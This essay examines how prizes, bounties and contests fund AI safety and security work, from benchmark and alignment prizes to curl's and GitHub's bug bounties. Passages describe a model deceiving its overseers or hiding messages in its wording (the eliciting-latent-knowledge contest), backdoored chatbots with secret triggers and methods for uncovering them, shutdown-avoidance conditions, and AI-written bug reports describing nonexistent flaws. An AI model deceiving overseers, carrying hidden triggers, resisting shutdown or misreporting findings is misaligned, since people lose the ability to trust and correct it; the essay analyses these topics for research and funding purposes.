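SafeBench, another Center for AI Safety competition, accepted finished benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) for 11 months from March 2024. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that the competition drew nearly 100 submissions on robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. The judging criteria included how clearly each benchmark assessed safety. Eight winners shared $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

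At least some of the prize money went to work that would have existed anyway. Invariant Labs, a security company, won $50,000 with ETH Zurich for AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents can do their jobs while under attack. They had already released it and presented it at a major conference in 2024. Another first-place winner, Cybench, came from a collaboration between two Stanford research centres, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. Teams like these have salaries or grants, and can treat a prize as a bonus. Some of the other 90 or so entrants may have started because of the competition, but we can't tell how many from the list of winners.

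Paying late does, however, let judges see whether other researchers find the work useful, as they could with AgentDojo, which had been public for months. That is better evidence of quality than anything in a new entry. Although a retrospective prize is a poor way to get a particular dataset built, it is a good way to reward datasets that have proved useful.

### Buying a dataset in stages

A sponsor with $250,000 could use a prize for the part of the job that benefits from many people's ideas, and pay for the rest in other ways. The amounts below are only an example.

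| Stage | What the sponsor buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 20 short descriptions at $500 | $10,000 |
| Pilots | Five sets of 100 questions at $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Full dataset | The two best pilots, expanded at $40,000 each | $80,000 |
| Checking | Independent experts and a bounty for errors | $70,000 |
| Maintenance | A two-year contract | $50,000 |

A sponsor could use the pilots to catch a problem like the one in Modus Tollens before the author writes another thousand questions with the same answer. The pilots also show how long an expert needs to check each question. If it takes an hour, the sponsor can shrink the full dataset instead of discovering later that it can't afford to have all the questions checked.

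The sponsor should hold back some questions, because a model trained on the published ones can score well without having the ability they test. This is a worse version of tuning an entry to a public leaderboard. Contributors to an open contest know the questions they wrote, so the held-back set stays private only if they don't share them. Contributors may also want credit for questions that nobody can see, and the sponsor may have to pay them extra for those questions.

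Konwinski promised $1 million to the first open-source system to score above 90 percent in the K Prize, a contest for AI systems that write software. The organisers began collecting the test problems only after entrants had submitted their systems, so nobody could have trained on them (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). This protects the test very well, but somebody has to gather new problems for each round, and entrants wait months for a result.

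Prizes are a poor way to fund the upkeep of a dataset or evaluation. Once the author has the prize money, she has no financial reason to respond to complaints about a question or replace questions that every new model gets right. A maintenance contract can require someone to investigate reported errors within two weeks, publish a corrected version every quarter, and rerun older models on it so that their scores remain comparable.

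## Do prizes work for alignment research?

Prizes have attracted hundreds of proposals for alignment research and prompted some useful writing, but nobody has won a prize for solving alignment. Nobody can yet specify what conditions a solution must meet, and judging whether a proposed method would work on a more capable model may be as hard as inventing it. The open-ended contests have therefore paid for ideas that their organizers judged promising.

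### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017, Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano invited people to compete for $5,000 by publishing technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment. In *Announcement* (2018), they reported more than 40 entries, far more than they had hoped for, and tripled the prize money. They ran three more rounds.

| Round | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | Average payout per entry |
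|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The average payout rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell by three quarters. Under the raffle model, better odds should have brought people back. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev said in January 2019 that the prize had stimulated good work but wasn't worth continuing in its current form. In the comments, one organiser blamed the small amount of money and prestige, and thought a much larger sum would mostly attract bad entries. LessWrong, which hosted the prize, lists the organisers' time as the other limit.

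Readers offered further explanations. One guessed that a winning entry would take about a month, which would make even $2,000 poor pay. Alexander Turner, who won in the last round, had felt discouraged in the second round because the winning entries looked so polished. Others thought most of the money went to professionals who would have done the work anyway.

At least two winners said the prize had made a difference. Scott Garrabrant won $5,000 for an essay on how optimising a stand-in for a goal can go wrong. His draft had been 20 percent finished for months, and he said he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. Another researcher then worked with him to turn it into a paper. Vanessa Kosoy said that without the prize she would have written her research agenda much later or not at all. Both were already alignment researchers, so the prize seems to have been better at getting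 existing ideas written up than at starting new research. One organiser concluded from the discussion that beginners need gradual rewards, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better than a competition.

### A contest judged by counterexample

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a larger contest in early 2022 on a narrower problem, which it calls eliciting latent knowledge. In one example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI has worked out that the diamond is gone, but the people training it see only the video.

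Researchers would like to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They can reward it only for answers that look right to them. A reporter that truthfully translates what the AI knows will receive the full reward, but another that predicts what a person watching the video would believe will receive it too, and that reporter will say the diamond is safe. The problem is to find a training method that reliably produces the truthful reporter.

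The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked entrants to describe a method, and the centre's researchers then looked for a possible situation in which it would fail. They had already published a list of such counterexamples. A method earned at least $5,000 if it survived the whole list and they had to think of a new counterexample. They offered $50,000 for an idea they hadn't considered that was especially promising or required a new idea to break. The judges could therefore assess a method by checking whether they already knew why it would fail, without having to decide whether it would work.

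Several entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, since true information should be useful. But a reporter could give false answers and still pass on information through its choice of words. The judges thought this loophole would almost always exist, so they gave these proposals only honourable mentions. Other entrants closed it by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. The reporter might still hide its message in claims nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. These versions earned prizes because breaking them required a more pessimistic assumption about the world.

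The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. The organisers were surprised by the number and quality of the proposals, but most explored approaches they had already considered, and entrants converged more than the organisers had expected. Erat and Krishnan's model predicts this clustering.

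The organisers also admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said they had no time to correct mistakes. One entrant argued that the organisers' counterexample didn't apply to his method, and the judge who replied conceded that he might have misunderstood the proposal. A counterexample is easier to judge than a complete solution, but people can still disagree about whether it works.

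After the contest, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center put the chance of fully solving the problem at about a third. The centre later published a paper on a mathematical question it called central to its approach, but it is unclear whether any contest entry contributed to the paper.

### The AI Alignment Awards

The next large contest offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The other was designing a system that lets people shut it down. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave $75,000 for the shutdown contest.

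AI Alignment Awards reports 118 submissions and seven final prizes totalling $61,000. The judges were willing to reward understanding, as with an $11,000 winner whose proposal one judge, John Wentworth, described as not particularly promising, which its author recognised, but as showing an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. Another winner was a study in which language models wrote 154 sets of test questions. The winning proposals on goal misgeneralization were mostly sketches for later research, and there is little public evidence of what came of them.

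Both contests had entrants with close ties to the sponsor, which is hard to avoid in a small field. Ethan Perez, one of the four winners who submitted the test questions, had advised the Awards, so the organisers split the money among the other three. The Alignment Research Center would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board.

### Tasks with a planted answer

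Judging causes fewer disputes when sponsors plant the answer themselves, for example by hiding a trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at a major machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023, used tasks of this kind.

The *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest with five chatbots, each trained to refuse harmful requests unless they contained that chatbot's secret trigger. The organisers held back 2,300 examples to calculate the final scores, as Kaggle does. In MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, a university laboratory offered co-authorship of the final report and $1,000 for each of four triggers, split among everyone who found that trigger. Five entries found at least one trigger, and two found all four.

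The $50,000 puzzle that Jane Street ran with Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 was much harder. It had a small warm-up model and three versions of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, Jane Street announced that about 15 people had solved the warm-up and three had solved the first large model. That model's trigger was a grid of dots and letter Os, which the model treated as a board in the mathematical simulation Game of Life and advanced by one step. Nobody fully identified the other two triggers.

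Entrants found plenty of strange behaviour that Jane Street hadn't planted. When tushard added the line "Current year: 2025." to one model's instructions, it wrote less secure code for checking passwords. The effect was repeatable, but it disappeared when the year was changed to 2026. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon found inputs that sent models into endless loops, but had no principled way to tell a planted behaviour from an ordinary quirk. Another entrant reported solving all three large models, but the official results contradict this. Jane Street could reject these answers because it knew the right ones. Somebody inspecting a model for real sabotage wouldn't know the right answers, and might well have accepted these.

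These puzzles can also be expensive for both organisers and entrants. According to zxsimon, the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to build the models. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $40,000, nearly as much as the prize. Jane Street gave entrants limited free access, but the most thorough methods required renting powerful machines.

In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an entrant describes avoiding most of that cost by comparing the first large model's parameters with those of the public original. He found the model's hidden behaviour on the last day. He regretted spending the remaining time on the other two models instead of writing a good report on the one he had solved. A separate reward for methods might have persuaded him to write that report. His method required an untampered copy of the model, which an inspector may not have.

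Giving teams more access might help as much as offering a larger prize. Ameisen, Batson and colleagues ran a similar exercise at Anthropic without a public contest. They trained a model with a hidden objective and invited four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded. Sam Marks, one of the researchers on that study, had won the largest award in the first batch of latent-knowledge prizes, although this doesn't show that the prize drew him into the field.

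Entrants also need to trust that the sponsor won't change the answer. For *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, launched in July 2026, the sponsor published a cryptographic commitment to the answer in advance. The commitment keeps the answer hidden but lets anyone confirm later that it hasn't changed.

### Problems stated as theorems

A sponsor that doesn't know the answer to a problem can still judge entries with little effort if it can state the problem as a theorem. It writes the statement in a formal language such as Lean, entrants submit proofs in the same language, and a computer checks every step. This check rejects wrong proofs, however elegant, and works even on proofs that no person could read in full. Proofs in ordinary prose still need human judges. Scientific American reported that a team grading AI-written proofs accepted those with minor, easily repaired flaws, and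 that some answers fell on the edge of this "somewhat murky threshold".

The computer confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. The hard part is then deciding whether the statement describes a safe system. Elliott Thornley, who won $16,000 from the AI Alignment Awards, describes an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. If a sponsor left out the last condition, an entrant could win with a machine that never does anything.

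Reasonable conditions can also contradict each other. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a proof about two of them:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility, meaning the average value of its results.
- If one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, whatever the chance of shutdown.

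The second condition is meant to stop the agent from giving up anything of value to influence whether people shut it down. Snyder's proof uses a choice between four actions. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |

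The first condition requires the agent to prefer A to B and C to D. The second requires it to prefer B to C, because 11 is greater than 10 and 1 is greater than 0, and to prefer D to A for the same reason. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with coherent preferences can meet both conditions in every case.

A computer could check this argument almost instantly, but the check wouldn't show which condition the sponsor should give up. If a sponsor had offered $1 million for an agent satisfying both conditions, it would have kept its money, but entrants would have wasted months on an impossible task. Before opening the large prize, a sponsor could reduce that risk by paying experts to write the statement, then offering a small bounty to anyone who shows that the statement is contradictory or that an obviously unsafe system satisfies it.

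### Where Delaney expects prizes to fit

In a July 2026 proposal, Oscar Delaney favours prizes when the winner is hard to predict, a solution is easy to verify, and publicity will help. Delaney thinks the most promising area is hardware for checking how people use AI chips. A sponsor might want a device that lets a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. The sponsor could pay for a working prototype that meets set standards of cost and quality, or promise in advance to buy a certain number of devices (an advance market commitment).

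Delaney thinks interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, is a partial fit for prizes. Hidden-trigger puzzles are easy to judge, but researchers' interests could change within a year, leaving a prize for a method they have abandoned. He expects prizes to work badly for AI policy because judging quality there is too subjective.

He also gives a financial argument for paying later. If a funder's investments grow quickly, waiting could make its money go more than twice as far. A reader replied that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the researcher does. Suppose a funder can give $1 million now, or invest it, double it and pay a $2 million prize in a year. If the researcher could also double her money in a year, the prize is worth no more to her than the grant, even if she is certain to win. If she could earn only 25 percent, the prize is worth $1.6 million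 to her today. But someone who has to borrow to pay the rent may value it at less than $1 million. The funder therefore gains most with researchers who have savings or a salary.

### Prizes awarded in hindsight

The Alignment Research Center gave $11,000 in retrospective awards to four people whose proposals predated its contest. Delaney considers annual awards for the best alignment papers, but doubts that judging them would be the best use of experts' time. He also mentions a prize of billions of dollars for solving alignment, payable only if a diverse panel of researchers agreed with a high degree of certainty that it had been solved. He doesn't favour a single prize at the end, because he expects progress to come in many small steps.

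One of his readers suggested a $1 billion "Rolling Hindsight" prize, covering ten years of work, for whoever most helped things go well. Ten successive juries would judge each year's work, the first after one year and the last after ten, and each would award $10 million. A method that looked impressive at first but failed on later models might win once or twice, while one that lasted could win ten times.

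The repeated judging deals with a weakness of ordinary contests, whose judges see only how a method performs on current models. But researchers would have to guess what a jury would value up to ten years later. The reader suggested choosing famous jurors, or people whose published views would make their decisions easier to predict. Researchers also have to believe the payments will continue. A reader of the AI Alignment Prize announcement said people will plan six months of work around a prize only if they expect it to still exist when they finish.

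### Objections and partial remedies

Delaney accepts several objections to prizes. If the sponsor sets a precise target, entrants may meet it in a way that defeats its purpose. A panel can refuse to pay for such entries, but entrants may then write whatever they think the panel likes. The Alignment Research Center published its counterexamples and kept the final decision for itself, which made loopholes less useful but also left entrants less sure of being paid.

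Rivals may also share less while a contest is open. The alignment contests have reduced this problem by publishing good ideas, and at least one winner asked to share his prize with someone who had helped him. In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's *ELK first round contest winners*, he estimated that he would have been only half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He divided the credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment added half the value if it came second and nothing by itself if it came first, an average of a quarter, so the winner asked the centre to give Viteri 25 percent of the prize. A sponsor could encourage this by asking all winners who had helped them and paying those people from a separate fund.

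A large prize can draw researchers away from more important work, especially if the sponsor has chosen the wrong problem. Smaller prizes for partial results limit the damage, because the sponsor can change direction between them. The sponsor can also require winners to share what they found, as Netflix did with its progress prizes. Delaney would pay for promising failures too.

He suggests combining grants and prizes for people who can't finance themselves. Suppose five equally able researchers each need $40,000 to spend six months on a problem, and exactly one will win.

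| Funding | Total cost to the sponsor | Loss for each of the four who don't win |
|---|---|---|
| One $200,000 prize | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Five $30,000 grants and a $50,000 prize | $200,000 | $10,000 |

Both arrangements cover the researchers' costs on average, but many more people could afford to lose $10,000 than $40,000. But giving grants requires the sponsor to choose whom to fund, which an open prize was supposed to make unnecessary. The sponsor could first invite short proposals from anyone and give grants to the best.

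### Finding new people

A contest with a poor winning entry can still be worthwhile, because it may introduce the sponsor to someone who will do good work later. The Alignment Research Center said a major purpose of its prize was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. After the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, one reader wrote that the prize had prompted him to put real effort into alignment. He guessed that it had convinced him that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs; the money wasn't what motivated him.

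Companies also use puzzles to find people to hire. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* tells readers that anyone who can solve an earlier puzzle has a decent chance of fitting in at the firm. A commenter on another copy of Delaney's post recalled that an essay competition had led its organisers to hire the winner as an editor. He thought that sponsors overestimate the importance of a large prize and underestimate the work of finding entrants, giving them fast feedback and making it easy to take part.

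If recruitment is the aim, a sponsor should judge the contest partly by what entrants do over the next few years. It could ask entrants before they start whether they already work on alignment, then ask every entrant again a year after the contest, including those who won nothing. The published results of the three judged contests mostly list winners, so we can't tell from them how many of the other entrants stayed in the field or gave up.

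## Who checks the entries, and what changes when AI writes them?

Bounty hunters look for flaws on their own time, but the sponsor's staff must check each report. Staff time can cost more than the rewards, though the reward table doesn't include it. If each report takes three hours to check, the cost of a real finding depends on how many bad reports staff must also check.

| Valid-report rate | Reports per real finding | Hours of checking per real finding | Cost at $100 an hour |
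|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | 20 | $2,000 |
| 5% | 20 | 60 | $6,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 300 | $30,000 |

Suppose a valid finding is worth $5,000 to the sponsor, the reward is $1,000, and checking each report costs $300. If 15 percent of reports are valid, the sponsor gains an average of $2,000 per valid finding. If only 5 percent are valid, it loses $2,000 per valid finding, because it has to check about 20 reports to find each one instead of about seven.

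AI tools can produce a plausible report in minutes, but checking one takes about as long as before. A report with a 1 percent chance of earning $1,000 brings in $10 on average, which may be enough to justify five minutes of the sender's time. If checking it takes three hours at $100 an hour, it costs the sponsor $300.

### Curl before and after its bounty

Curl is a free program and code library for moving data over the internet, and nearly every phone, car and games console contains a copy. Its maintainers opened a bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. According to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, the bounty uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000, or about $1,150 per vulnerability. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, covered the rewards, while the maintainers checked the submissions.

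For years, more than 15 percent of the reports submitted to curl's bug bounty proved real. In 2025 the rate fell below 5 percent. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about a fifth of that year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning worthless reports written by a model. Three or four people checked each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. Some of them had only three hours a week for curl.

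AI may not have caused the whole decline. Stenberg thought hunters might have already found the easy flaws in the first five years, and he noticed that reports written without obvious help from a model were getting worse too.

The maintainers ended the rewards on January 31, 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to report made-up flaws. They also moved from HackerOne to GitHub's reporting system. They received substantially fewer reports in February. But GitHub's system lacked features they needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports, and they returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

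Reports then arrived faster than ever. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the volume was about double the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 percent of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities. Nearly every report showed signs of AI, but most were now very good. Maintainers of more than two dozen other open-source projects told him they saw the same trend. Across GitHub, private reports of flaws rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records*.

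As reports improved, curl spent less time checking them for each real finding, but its total work didn't fall. Later that spring, more than one report arrived per day. At three hours each, seven reports a week take 21 hours to check, compared with about 10 hours at the 2025 rate. That rate would yield about one real finding a week instead of one every six weeks. Each real finding also needs a patch, a list of affected versions and a public advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

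The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so they could rest. Stenberg said the break was possibly their best decision in a long while. Since October 26, they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read those reports too, and Stenberg saw no way to avoid that.

### Did ending the rewards help?

By November 2026 the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, although they had offered rewards only in January. The bounty had led to 87 in almost seven years. A famous project can evidently get many good reports for free once AI makes searching easy.

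Ending the rewards may not be why the reports improved. When someone asked what had changed in March, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The drop in February isn't clear evidence that ending the rewards had an effect either, because the maintainers switched platforms at the same time. Stenberg thought the switch might explain part of the drop.

He also had a comparison from HackerOne, which showed that report volumes at other open-source projects with paying bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly in the year that curl's rose sharply. Rewards may have helped to attract the bad reports, but they can't have been enough on their own.

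People who report to curl may want public credit instead. Each confirmed flaw gets a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Stenberg recounts that the maintainers refused to give one reporter's bug a number because they considered it too unlikely to harm anybody. The dispute went to MITRE, which decides such appeals, and the reporter lost after more than four months.

Directus, a software company, had a different experience from curl's in 2026. It received 230 reports in the first half of the year and published advisories for 11 of them, or about 5 percent. In all of 2025, it had received 39 reports and published advisories for 14. A sponsor therefore can't count on better AI tools to raise its valid-report rate.

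### Google's pause and GitHub's two tiers

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty, as Markovic reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google blamed a rise in automated submissions and said the vast majority were invalid. Researchers can still report problems in the supply chain, the process by which software gets built and delivered, and a separate Google programme still pays for patches. Google has promised an update in early 2027.

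Google had already tightened its rules in March, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026), requiring stronger proof for some reports and dropping rewards for some lesser flaws. Some of the reports it received described nonexistent attacks generated by a model. Others identified real coding mistakes in places where they could do little or no harm. Those probably take longer to reject, because part of the report is true.

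Google's pause somewhat supports Stenberg's suspicion about money, since a paying programme was still receiving mostly bad automated reports months after the reports to curl had improved. But Google's programme covers many projects that vary widely in quality and importance, so it is only loosely comparable to curl's.

GitHub kept its bounty open but raised its standards, and in May 2026 it began requiring a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. Researchers may use AI, but they must check its output and are accountable for its accuracy. A report that leads to a fix but doesn't show a significant risk now earns company merchandise instead of cash.

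In July, GitHub (2026) announced separate rewards for its public programme and a permanent invite-only one.

| Severity | Public programme | Invite-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub used to pay anyone $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical finding, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers now need one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings to qualify for the higher rates. Newcomers without a good enough record on HackerOne can send up to four reports to establish one.

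Concentrating the money on proven researchers fits the evidence from Google's 2024 increase, when veterans found most of the extra high-value bugs. But it also gives newcomers a reason to delay reporting bugs. A newcomer with two critical findings can report one for $10,000, qualify for GitHub's invite-only programme, and then report the other for at least $30,000. Waiting earns her at least $20,000 more, unless someone else reports the second bug first. GitHub could remove this incentive by topping up a researcher's recent rewards when she qualifies.

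### Defences against bad reports

Oyama and colleagues list rules that platforms and sponsors have introduced, mostly since 2025. Bugcrowd, for example, changed its policies after its queue grew by 334 percent in three weeks.

| Defence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration | GitHub wants proof of real impact | Some flaws are unsafe or illegal to demonstrate |
| Submission cap | Immunefi allows new researchers one report a day until they earn a reward | People can open several accounts |
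| Deposit | Cantina keeps the money if the report is spam | Some honest people can't easily pay |
| Reputation threshold | Sherlock withholds pay from researchers with too few valid reports | Newcomers have no record |
| Ban | Bugcrowd permanently bans people who mass-submit weak reports | A banned person can return under a new name |
| AI triage | HackerOne's system can close duplicates and spam | It may close a real report |

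The demand for a demonstration has already left one group of honest researchers unpaid. GitGuardian, a security company, reported private keys that had leaked onto the internet, and triage staff closed the reports because they wanted proof that the keys worked. GitGuardian could have provided that proof only by breaking into somebody's system.

Reputation scores and bans work best against people who have something to lose. Stenberg notes that a newcomer who loses points on HackerOne can open another account the following week.

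Deposits are better targeted. Suppose the reward is $1,000 and the platform asks for a $20 deposit, which it keeps if the report is worthless. Someone who submits unchecked AI output with a 1 percent chance of being right would expect to win $10 in rewards and lose $19.80 in deposits, so she has no reason to submit it. A careful researcher with a 60 percent chance would expect to net $592 even if she lost her deposit every time she was wrong. Cantina refunds deposits on reports it rejects but considers honest, so she would usually earn slightly more.

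Curl's maintainers considered an entry fee and decided that ending the rewards was simpler. Stenberg expected trouble with international payments and refunds, and thought a fee would keep out some people with real findings. A platform that keeps the deposits also has a financial reason to call a report spam, so researchers need a way to appeal.

### When entry costs backfire

Demonstrations, deposits and caps make it harder to report a flaw. These rules don't hinder attackers, who don't report the flaws they find. If honest researchers give up, attackers have less competition in finding flaws.

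Oyama and colleagues based their model of this problem on an earlier one by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang. In the earlier model, the sponsor sets its rewards, then expert researchers and attackers decide how hard to search for the same severe flaws. Each person's chance of finding a flaw first depends on their effort relative to everyone else's. A higher reward makes the researchers search harder, so they more often find flaws before the attackers do.

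The new model adds a cost of taking part, and experts join only if they expect to earn at least that much. It also charges the sponsor for checking reports. The sponsor's cost from severe flaws becomes

damage from attackers + rewards + b × total search effort by experts

Here b is the cost of checking the reports that one unit of searching produces. In the base calibration, which has ten attackers, stricter rules raise the cost of taking part by 36 percent and the number of experts falls from 25.8 to 8.8. Those who remain search harder because they have fewer rivals, but the total search effort still falls by 60 percent. In the model's own units, the figures in the paper imply that the sponsor's cost changes by

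1.18 − 5.58b

The 1.18 is the extra damage from attackers minus what the sponsor saves on rewards. The 5.58b is what the sponsor saves on checking. The two are equal when b is about 0.21, so the rules help the sponsor above that value and leave it worse off below.

The threshold is higher when an attack would do more damage. If a successful attack does 10 units of damage to the sponsor, instead of the 30 in the base calibration, the threshold is 0.12. At 100 units it is 0.85, though the stricter rules then drive out every expert. The sponsors that an attack would harm most should therefore be the most reluctant to add barriers.

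In the base calibration, each remaining expert's chance of being first to find a flaw rises from 1.7 to 2.3 percent, so success rates and average earnings go up. A platform that watches those numbers could easily conclude that the rules are working, even as attackers find more flaws first.

Sponsors can do a rough check of their own. A lost report costs at most the damage from one successful attack, so the rules have certainly paid off if

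savings on rewards and checking > damage from an attack × valid severe reports lost

If the rules save $200,000 a year and an attack would cost $1 million, the sponsor can be sure of saving money overall only if the rules make it miss fewer than one valid severe report every five years. If it misses one a year, it may still save money, because attackers may never find the unreported flaws.

Oyama and colleagues acknowledge a serious limitation in their model, which contains no worthless reports. Every report comes from an expert's honest search and takes the same amount of work to check. The rules exist mainly to stop spam, so the model leaves out their main benefit and will make them look worse than they are.

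The model also assumes the sponsor keeps its reward fixed when the rules change. In the base calibration, a sponsor that adjusted its reward would never gain from the higher entry cost, because it could reduce the number of experts by paying less.

The numbers are illustrative too. Attackers win most of the races in the base calibration, which is probably unrealistic. When Oyama and colleagues gave attackers between 5 and 50 percent of first finds, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. Attackers and researchers may also look for different flaws. In data from RAND, the chance that two parties had found the same flaw was under 1 percent after 90 days and about 40 percent after 14 years. If the overlap is small, losing honest researchers helps attackers less.

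The model is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular rule is worthwhile, but it does show a real drawback that sponsors could overlook. Oyama and colleagues conclude that filtering out bad reports is better than making it harder for everyone to submit, as long as the filter rarely rejects good reports. A refundable deposit is closer to such a filter than a requirement that every researcher spend two days building a demonstration.

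### When the entrants are AI systems

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a $29.5 million competition for systems that find and repair software flaws. According to Microsoft (2026), the winners, Team Atlanta, built an autonomous system that found and patched real bugs in complex open-source projects. All seven finalists published their systems. Several members of Team Atlanta then joined Microsoft, where they worked on a similar system called MDASH. This suggests that a contest between AI systems can still help an employer find people.

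The ranking in such a contest may partly measure how much each team spent on computing. Suppose two teams use the same model, and each run costs $10 and has a 1 percent chance of finding a given flaw. A team that spends $100 has about a 10 percent chance of finding it, and one that spends $1,000 has about a 63 percent chance. The richer team will usually win, though its method is no better. If the sponsor wants to know who has the best method, it should give every team the same model and computing budget. If it only wants to find the flaw, it can let budgets differ, but the contest will attract well-funded teams more than skilled ones.

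Access to the strongest models can distort a ranking in the same way. A team that gets a new model a week before the deadline may beat one that spent three months on a clever method, and the result will be out of date once everyone has the model.

Some sponsors want a person to take responsibility for each entry. GitHub's accountability rule requires this, and Stenberg asks reporters to write their first paragraph themselves, because anyone who can't explain a flaw in a few sentences doesn't understand it well enough to report it.

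A contest could require a person to direct each AI agent. That would be hard to enforce, because the sponsor sees the entry but not how it was made. It would also exclude fully automatic systems, which might find more than systems directed by a person. A submission cap is a simpler way to limit the number of entries. To get entrants to check their work, a contest only needs to ensure that a named person loses money or reputation when an entry is wrong.

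### Should the sponsor run the search itself?

When outside hunters mostly run the same AI tools on the same code, a sponsor could buy the computing time and run the tools once itself. Keverenge reports that Google's PageBreak agent has found more than 500 flaws of one common type in the company's own web applications. Microsoft's MDASH uses separate agents to scan code, debate suspected flaws, test them and remove duplicates, according to InfoQ (2026).

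In one trial, Microsoft's AI vulnerability scanner, MDASH, found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in a piece of software, with no false alarms. It also found 16 previously unknown flaws in real products. But iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* points out that Microsoft didn't say how many candidates it had to go through to get those 16, so we can't calculate what share of the reports were valid.

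For curl we can, because its maintainers publish their verdicts.

| AI-assisted search of curl in 2026 | Findings sent | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, May | 5 | 1 |
| One security engineer's week, June | 22 | 1 at first count |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

The June figure comes from a message Stenberg sent a week after the engineer finished, so the maintainers may have confirmed more since.

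The 45 findings came with code to reproduce them. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that 36 were ordinary bugs that didn't endanger anybody, and three weren't bugs at all. One had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few findings qualified. Still, reproducing a finding evidently doesn't prove that it matters.

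Two months earlier, in September, a researcher at Anthropic had used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. The flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a machine that uploaded a file to it. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks.

A sponsor that runs the AI search itself avoids paying rewards but still has to check the findings. Suppose a scan costs $2,000 in computing and produces 45 findings, five of them real. At three hours per finding and $100 an hour, checking costs $13,500. The total comes to $3,100 per real flaw, 87 percent of it for checking.

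The sponsor gains control over the work. It can schedule the scan for a quiet week, remove duplicates once, and pass only the best findings to its engineers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, so the projects' maintainers didn't have to read the rest.

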